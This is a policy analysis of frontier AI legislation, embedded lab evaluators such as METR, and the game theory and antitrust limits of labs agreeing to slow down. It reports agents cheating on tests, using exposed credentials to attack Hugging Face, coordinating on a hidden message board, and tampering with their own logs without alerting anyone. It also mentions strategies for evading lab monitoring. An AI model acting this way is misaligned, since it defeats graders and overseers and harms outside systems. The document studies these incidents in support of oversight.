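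The bill would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. One set of rules would be simpler for the labs, but if federal officials chose not to act, the states would have little room to act themselves.

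The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September the bill still hadn't had a hearing. Obernolte hoped to get one in November and said Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow", while House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

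Two other proposals address parts of the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced on 23 July, would require companies to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. Without them, an order to stop might be impossible to carry out. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing at the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

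### Amodei's five principles for legislation

In June 2026, Amodei asked for a government power to block a model's deployment. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he extended his proposals to training and internal use.

| Principle | What a frontier lab would have to accept | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessing the risks, disclosing serious incidents, and showing key sensitive material to evaluators or regulators | Before training or internal deployment, as well as before release |
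| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed organisations, with a government power to block | Before release, and for internal training and deployment |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | While the lab operates at the frontier |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Before a significantly more capable model helps to improve future ones |
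| Pacing | Safety and security requirements that rise with capability | Before a lab trains or deploys a model above a set threshold |

Embedding would be compulsory at every frontier company. The evaluators could work for governments or for government-licensed private organisations, and Amodei again cited bank supervision as the template. A government evaluator could take evidence directly to the agency that can block a model, but a private one would need a legal duty to report to that agency, because its confidentiality agreement with the lab might otherwise prevent disclosure.

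The fifth principle goes furthest beyond the FRONTIER Act. It would let an agency block a model that was too capable for the lab's safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power and suggested giving the role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute. In an article on the FRONTIER Act, the Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. The foundation thought CAISI should supply respected testing methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. That division would protect CAISI's working relationship with the labs, but the agency making the decision would have to rely on CAISI's experts.

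Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A lab that complied with it would still be liable for harm caused by its own carelessness. Ignoring a finding would then have another consequence, because the lab would find an evaluator's written warning awkward to explain in court.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's team should at least be well placed to check the computing records for those 14 days.

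### Replies to the essay

Many replies called the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI, argued that lawmakers should prohibit systems too powerful for humans to control. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

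Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14-day wait. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that once AI could improve itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 days, the proposed legal minimum, would add 360 days, a more serious delay but still only about a year.

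Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, argued that regulating model by model cannot work because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might later do. They warned that companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. Their objection applies to embedded evaluation as a whole. It is a strong argument against treating a passed review as proof of safety, but a weaker one against a power to stop a lab over a specific fault, because nobody needs to predict a model's behavior to see that a monitor is skipping long sessions.

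thezvi supported the principles but asked what would give them force. He doubted that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a company determined to game them would find difficult. Anthropic, he noted, had already written one safety framework for California's law alongside the policy it actually follows. He saw embedded evaluators as a partial answer, since they could judge whether a report was adequate.

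Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the essay very good but said he did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block models only over imminent catastrophic harm. That limit contradicts Amodei's fifth principle. Amodei has promised to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock proposed testing this by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

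Opponents of federal rules distrust the regulator more than the labs. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the switch. He also expected large labs to write the rules and shut out smaller rivals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The FRONTIER Act includes hearings, court review and reports to Congress, which would partly address his complaint about officials.

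The second complaint has some basis in a draft that Anthropic reportedly circulated in Congress. A critic quoted by Hot Air said that the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 computing operations. The largest current models use about 10^27, a hundred times more, and the California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26. A low threshold could cover much smaller developers, but legislators can fix that by changing one number.

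David Sacks had objected to Amodei's earlier proposals in August. He compared federal testing to the "DMV", the American driving-licence office known for its queues, and noted that regulators take years to approve new aircraft and drugs. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quoted Sacks's prediction that China would win as a result. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls, so that American labs keep a large enough lead over China to give up some of it for safety. He says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, three waits of 60 days could shorten it by six months.

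President Trump has made a similar argument about China, and in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His view may matter most, because a federal law needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

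## Judging whether embedded evaluation finds what matters

A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei wants, would be justified only if people inside a lab found serious problems that they would have missed from outside. METR has had deepening access to labs since 2025, so its work allows a first judgement. It is useful to compare each of METR's findings with what a careful reader could have worked out from the lab's public documents.

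### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR started with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, and the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a follow-up question that led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about its model's raw reasoning. If training penalises a model for revealing bad intentions there, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Readers of the public documents could not have discovered this, because Anthropic itself had apparently been mistaken.

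METR's other checks were more limited. Anthropic invited any willing staff to talk to METR privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer models.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect, because other testing had found mild misbehaviour that the assessment missed. A well-informed outsider could have made a large part of that argument from published research.

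Inside access added details that were harder to guess. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes two that Anthropic had disclosed only in private correspondence. The first was that Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. The second was that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological flaws, and the model was probably less capable at this than Anthropic had reported. The lower capability was mildly good news, but METR took the flaws as a reason to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

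METR's sharpest criticism concerned a staff survey that was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and wrote that none of them thought it met the threshold. The company had already disclosed that five had first answered differently and that it had followed up with them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) added, from private information, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability on the form was also "less than 50%", so the other 15 employees could all have put the chance at 40% and the result would have looked the same.

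METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. METR had relied on similar evidence in March. Inside access therefore helped METR more in finding weak arguments than in establishing that the model was safe. When only a lab's staff use a model, there is no such public record, so the case for its safety has to rest on the inside evidence.

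Reviewers of chemical and biological risks have had less information. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public information. The reviewers could not verify the key claims themselves and called for someone to do so. They pointed to SecureBio's pilot review of an earlier risk report as a model. Under that approach, the assessor receives all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion, asks follow-up questions and publishes a view of the risk.

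SecureBio had a harder time testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, but SecureBio received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit the time it had. A team already inside the lab could at least have started earlier.

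### Internal deployment at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It used its access to four companies' internal models, together with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarised the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment.

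The motive came from how models pursue hard tasks. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who covers AI risk, reported that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very difficult programming task. Agents usually have limited computing power, so one that keeps pursuing a task might take more than it was allotted.

METR used the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring to study the opportunity. The test exposed weaknesses, at least one of which Anthropic fixed within a day. The tester, David Rein, thought the monitors could easily miss any single rogue action. But he also thought a badly misaligned model would need many actions to do real damage and would get caught within days or, at most, weeks. He compiled 32 strategies for evading the monitoring, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

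An outsider could have learned from public documents that models cheat, because companies publish some cheating rates, though these are usually for easier tasks and therefore much lower. The gaps in Anthropic's monitoring were not visible from outside, and most of the details are still not public. According to METR (2026), Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some of METR's own staff saw a redacted version. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic was the only one of the four companies that had invited such a test, so METR knew less about how well the others' monitors would withstand an attack.

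### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed.

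Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Hundreds of them still worked on ways to deceive the automatic grader, because they wrongly expected it to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated.

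On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the attack spread across the message board, and about 700 agents eventually took part, mainly to learn how the grader worked. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found no agent that actually alerted one.

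The investigators nearly missed a large part of this. During their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and found that most of the attack's authors were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, selected by searching for any agent that had used the board.

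Using about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the remaining one. If the transcripts had covered the message authors in only 95% of cases, a sample of 100 would have produced at most one failure about 4% of the time. The investigators' estimate that coverage was "well over 95%" was therefore reasonable.

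The extra visits led to a finding that the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. On the second-to-last day, they discovered that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small tests aimed at the automatic grader, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

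In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra listed five things she got badly wrong when she knew only what OpenAI and the press had published. She had thought that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of notes between them might be garbled, and that they were trying to get the answers to their tasks. She had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to go to such lengths to manipulate their logs. The list is unusually direct evidence of what an expert can miss from outside, although she wrote it in hindsight. OpenAI revealed several key details at a security conference about a week after the investigation began, so the public would have learned some of this anyway.

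Two months before the attack, the four-company study had found that agents cheated when their tasks were too hard, which was also the motive in the attack. Wijk and Cotra had led that study too, yet the attack was far more severe than Cotra expected. This is partly because the study covered February and March, while OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A team that visits every six months can be out of date within weeks. That may be the best argument from these projects for keeping evaluators inside the labs continuously, provided they see the training logs where such behaviour first appears.

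### How much six people can read

Suppose one log in 10,000 shows the behaviour a team is looking for. A log picked at random then has a 0.9999 chance of not showing it, so a team that reads *n* random logs has a 1 − 0.9999ⁿ chance of finding at least one case. The table assumes that six people each read 100 logs a day.

| Logs read at random | Chance of finding at least one case | Working days for six people |
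|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10% | Under 2 |
| 7,000 | About 50% | 12 |
| 30,000 | About 95% | 50 |
| 46,000 | About 99% | 77 |

So the team needs ten working weeks to be fairly sure of seeing the behaviour once, and one case may not be enough to explain it. If the team reads 30,000 logs and finds nothing, it can conclude only that the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 logs. At a lab whose agents produce ten million logs a month, there could still be almost 1,000 cases a month.

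Even this overstates how fast a person can read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to several million tokens. One million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, drawing on his experience of security audits, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He said that two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

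The calculation supports Krell if the team's job is to read everything. But METR's most useful discoveries at Anthropic came from questioning the company's claims, and investigators at OpenAI learned more about their evidence from the 100-message check than they would have from reading another 100 transcripts. A small team can do a lot by testing whether the lab's own coverage is as good as the lab thinks. It should also publish a list of the areas it did not examine, because readers will otherwise assume it looked everywhere.

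### What automated search changes

A team can have an AI model read every log and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose there are a million logs, 100 of which show the behaviour, and the search flags 90% of the real cases and 0.5% of the harmless logs. People would have to read 90 real cases and about 5,000 false alarms, which six reviewers could do in less than nine working days. If they instead read the same number of logs chosen at random, they would have about a 40% chance of finding even one case.

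Anthropic used a search of this kind after running 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from other deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

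That left 92 transcripts, few enough for people to read, but reading them could not show what the search had missed. Even if the search had overlooked 1,000 harmful chats, someone who read 30,000 unflagged ones at random would have had only about a 20% chance of finding any. A better check is to plant harmful examples of several kinds and count how many the search catches.

The Hugging Face investigators also depended on automated search. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, in which the investigators later found serious errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for tampered records missed the tampering by the agent that had founded the message board.

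Other errors were less random. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. It was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they were not confident they would have. They still thought the work would have been completely infeasible without it in the time they had.

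Running the search again with another company's model would make shared blind spots or collusion less likely. Wiblin noted that labs mostly use their own models as monitors, because getting permission to use a competitor's is a hassle. An embedded team could ask for that permission as part of its agreement.

People make mistakes with automated flags too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that staff had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Such mistakes are understandable if 98% of flags are false, as in the example above. Evaluators could re-examine a random sample of the flags that lab staff dismissed.

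### Recognised tests and immature methods

Even a thorough search of the logs from a staged test may mislead if the model knew it was a test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. METR raised the same problem in both of its sabotage reviews. In the first, it suggested that a model might learn during training to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, in which case reading the reasoning would not help.

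Embedded evaluators can rely less on staged tests because they can read records of real work. They can also take a recorded incident, change one detail and rerun the model many times. Anthropic has been doing this to learn whether its models knew they had reached the real internet when they broke into outside systems during cyber tests. An outsider could not properly repeat these experiments without the original records.

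This does not remove the problem, since a model that always suspects it is being watched could also behave well in the logs. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested, and attacked in order to beat the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was now pretty strong evidence that current AIs do not game their tasks for very long-term goals. That is reassuring about today's models, but evaluators will have to keep checking as models change.

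Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, objected more broadly that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said that moving from one model to many interacting agents adds sources of variation. Mallen agreed that test results are hard to apply outside the settings that produced them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce replied that evaluations are still among the industry's best evidence about safety.

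The critics are right that the science of predicting what a model will do is immature, and METR's October study of research speed at Anthropic showed that evaluators can disagree even when they have inside access. But much of the useful inside work so far has not involved prediction. Evaluators can already count survey answers, check whether training affected a model's reasoning, and find out whether a set of transcripts is complete.

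### Signs that it works, or has become a formality

Whether the lab changes anything in response to findings is a better measure than the number of findings, because a short list could mean either a careful lab or an idle team. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version contained 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. If evaluators publish for a year and the lab never corrects a claim or repairs a safeguard in response, the arrangement is probably a formality.

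Repairs also have to last, and a team that stays can check whether an old fault has returned. In spring 2026, months after METR asked about pressure on the model's reasoning, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on that reasoning in a fraction of its runs. It then froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. The two cases may have had different causes.

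Readers can also look at how evaluators got their evidence. It is a good sign if the evaluators report, as Wijk and colleagues did, who selected the records, how complete those records were and what the lab did when the evaluators found a gap. Warning signs include the lab always choosing the sample and promised time repeatedly shrinking, as it did for SecureBio.

A separate organisation could test the evaluators directly by planting harmless faults in a lab's records, with the lab's permission but without telling the evaluators where. If they found 14 of 20 faults, the public would have a rough measure of how much they miss. The faults would need to vary, because evaluators could otherwise learn to find only the usual ones.

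Real incidents provide a similar test. Whenever one becomes public, the evaluators could state whether they had access to the relevant records, whether they examined them and whether they warned the lab. For instance, Anthropic's models breached outside systems during tests in another organisation's environment. Anthropic later acknowledged that its monitoring had missed such evaluations, and a team that studied only internal deployment would have missed them too. One such miss is a reason to widen the team's scope. If incidents kept happening in areas the team had examined and found sound, the lab would need better evaluators, but if they kept happening in areas the lab had closed to the team, the problem would be the agreement.

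## Why competing labs find it hard to act together

An embedded team can examine only the lab that lets it in. If METR found that Anthropic trains and monitors its models well, it could still know nothing about how xAI trains its own, and either company could produce a dangerous model.

Using what evaluators verify to support a shared slower pace is a separate and harder problem than getting every lab to admit them. A lab can admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, though it will lose some staff time, face some embarrassment and perhaps reveal a few secrets. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers, researchers and its lead. In July 2026, lab employees signed a letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

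### Which labs support embedded evaluators

By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with named evaluators, while the other large labs had mostly offered general support. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), argued that all frontier companies should embed evaluators. It linked to posts by five executives who had called for something similar: Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

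Google has gone furthest of the other labs. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed a variation of Amodei's plan within hours. Google also signed the less demanding White House Accord. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

Musk replied to the essay, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this backed Amodei's argument without proposing any policy. xAI and Meta also signed the Accord. Meta had let METR test its internal models in the spring, but none of the letter's five executives was from Meta. Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators, but Microsoft did not sign the Accord.

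General support of this kind is easy to give, so Amodei wants a law binding every frontier lab, including those unwilling to cooperate. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in the autumn would require the largest developers to accept regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Those evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Regular reviews would still provide less oversight than the permanent teams Amodei's essays describe.

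### Amodei's "race to the top"

Until such a law exists, Amodei hopes competition will lead other labs to follow. In the second part of his essay, he defines a "race to the top" as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

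The events of September fit his account, since Altman matched the promise of employee-like access on the day Amodei made it. OpenAI then gave its assessors much less. thezvi thought neither lab had fully delivered, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect. A lab can quickly copy a promise, and job candidates rarely know enough to tell whether the lab is keeping it. The race would work better if labs published their evaluators' terms in a common format, so that recruits and customers could compare them.

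Labs have cooperated more directly when they had to give up little. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own, and found concerning behaviour in two others, especially around misuse. It is encouraging that Anthropic publicly credited a rival's models, but neither lab had to slow down or reveal how it trained its models.

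Amodei admits that his race to the top strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he finds the best current practices "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, as Amodei concedes, a company can lead on safety from second place.

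thezvi has the better of this argument where pace is concerned. A rival can admit evaluators to win over a few recruits without giving up its position, but a slower pace could cost it far more than those recruits are worth.

### A game between two labs

Amodei's second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes one possible form. Once a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a given success rate, it would have to pass set alignment checks before development continued. Labs could also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

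Any such agreement would tempt each lab to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem after a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected.

Suppose two labs have agreed to hold back and each must decide whether to keep its word. A lab that races secretly while the other holds back gets a payoff of T. If both hold back, each gets R, and if both race, each gets P. T is the largest of the three, and R is normally larger than P. Evaluators at the labs detect a breach with probability p, and the other lab then races too, which leaves the cheat with P. On average, secret racing therefore pays

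(1 − p)T + pP.

Holding back pays at least as well when R is no smaller than this amount, which means that

p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. Evaluators would only need to catch more than half of all breaches, but each lab would have to know that they did.

An outside rival makes this harder. Suppose a third lab outside the agreement takes customers from both labs while they hold back, and R falls to 4. The threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If R falls to 2, the same as P, even certain detection leaves the labs indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it. If R falls below P, the labs would rather race openly than keep the agreement, so better evaluators cannot make it hold.

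The formula assumes that each lab knows the payoffs, cares only about its own, and decides once. It also assumes that a breach is all or nothing, and that evaluators raise no false alarms and catch a cheating lab before it gains anything. The only punishment it includes is that the other lab starts racing. For simplicity, the outside rival reduces R without changing T or P. The table changes one assumption or payoff at a time.

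| Case | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 | 50% |
| An outside rival cuts R to 4 | 75% |
| Evaluators catch the cheat late, so it gets 4 instead of 2 | 67% |
| False alarms end the agreement a fifth of the time when both labs comply | 60% |
| A caught cheat also pays a fine worth 8 | 25% |

Speed matters as much as thoroughness. A team with a 20% chance each month of noticing a breach has a 49% chance of finding it within three months and a 59% chance within four. The four-month figure is above the basic threshold, but by then the lab may already have the model it was racing to build. The legal powers in the FRONTIER Act would matter for pacing too, because they would make moderately good detection sufficient, as the fine in the last row shows.

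Even when detection is good enough, both labs may race because each expects the other to. Suppose a lab that holds back while its rival cheats undetected gets 0. If evaluators catch 60% of breaches, a lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If they catch 90%, that threshold falls to about 6%. Evaluators can therefore replace much of the trust that rival labs lack. These numbers are invented, but better detection would lower the threshold with other numbers too.

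### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, which meant accepting the worst payoff in this game if it had to. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

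A Lawfare article quotes a market-leading lab as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest rivals did the same and outsiders could verify it. In the game, this lab offers to hold back if it can see that the other lab is holding back.

There is a reasonable case for replacing an absolute pledge to stop with one that depends on what rivals do. If a careful lab stops alone and a careless rival takes its place at the frontier, the danger may not fall much, and a company is likely to abandon a pledge that would ruin it. But a conditional pledge does not constrain a lab as long as nobody can verify what its rivals are doing. A lab that makes such a pledge sincerely should therefore want evaluators inside its competitors, almost as much as they should want evaluators inside that lab.

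### What theories of AI racing add

Verification could also make a race more dangerous by revealing labs' capabilities to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest capability after that sacrifice builds the AI, and the less speed it gave up, the more likely a disaster for everyone. In their model, the danger increased with more teams and more hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also increased when teams knew more about their own and each other's capabilities.

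Suppose that, in a two-team version of the model, full safety lowers a team's capability by one unit and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both know that the leader is 0.3 units ahead, the leader will adopt only 30% of full safety, because with any more the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety. In the model, the chance of disaster is then 70%. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't tell when cutting safety would win the race, so it has less reason to do it.

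Anthropic's new condition about having a significant lead follows a similar logic. The finding also suggests a risk in what evaluators publish. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is useful to the public, but OpenAI can also use it to judge how quickly it may have to improve its own models to keep up.

This objection is weaker when applied to verifying a promise. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, and the dangerous information is about capability, not compliance. Evaluators could therefore report that a lab had observed its waiting period without revealing how capable its next AI system was.

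In their 2019 paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield give five conditions that would make AI developers more willing to cooperate. These conditions correspond closely to the parts of the game.

| Condition | In the game | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the other to hold back | Evaluators at both labs |
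| Shared upside | A higher R | Customers and recruits who reward careful labs |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss for a lab that holds back alone | Short commitments that end when a rival breaches them |
| Low advantage | A lower T | Fast detection and fines |
| Shared downside | A lower P | Evidence of what an uncontrolled race could do |

Embedded evaluators contribute most directly to trust and fast detection. The attack on Hugging Face may have done more than any evaluator's report to convince labs that a race would be bad for them. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and he later said that AI development might need pacing so that society had time to adapt. If both labs valued a race at 0 instead of 2, the detection rate they needed would fall from 50% to 40%.

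### Secrets that could pass between rivals

There are so few qualified evaluators that some will work at rival labs at the same time, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is especially awkward for pacing, because evaluators verifying that a lab is holding back need to know how much computing power it uses, what it is training and how much of its research its models do. Anthropic treats much of this information as commercially sensitive.

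The separation between METR's Anthropic team and its other staff also makes it hard to compare labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to use no more than 20% of their computing power for automated research, Anthropic might count failed experiments while OpenAI left them out. Separate teams could then report that each lab had fully complied, even if one did far more of this research than the other.

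The labs and their evaluators could agree on definitions before anyone starts counting. Each team would then tell a neutral office only that its lab was within the limit, that it was over the limit, or that the team could not judge. These answers would reveal very little about methods or plans. But if a team reported a breach and the lab denied it, somebody would have to examine the evidence. A government official with no link to the lab or its rival would be the best choice, because the rival would be asked to trust the verdict without seeing the records behind it.

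A neutral office would also reduce a legal risk. An evaluator who passed one lab's development plans to another could help them coordinate unlawfully, even if neither lab had stolen anything.

### Antitrust limits on agreeing a pace

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. The firm thought an agreement to slow down would look very different from an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each lab set its own timetable.

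Embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate, so antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to agreeing on a shared pace. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies may have sought more than that. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

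Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and Lehane did not think one was needed to talk about safety. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and an order ending the agreement. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint presents Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

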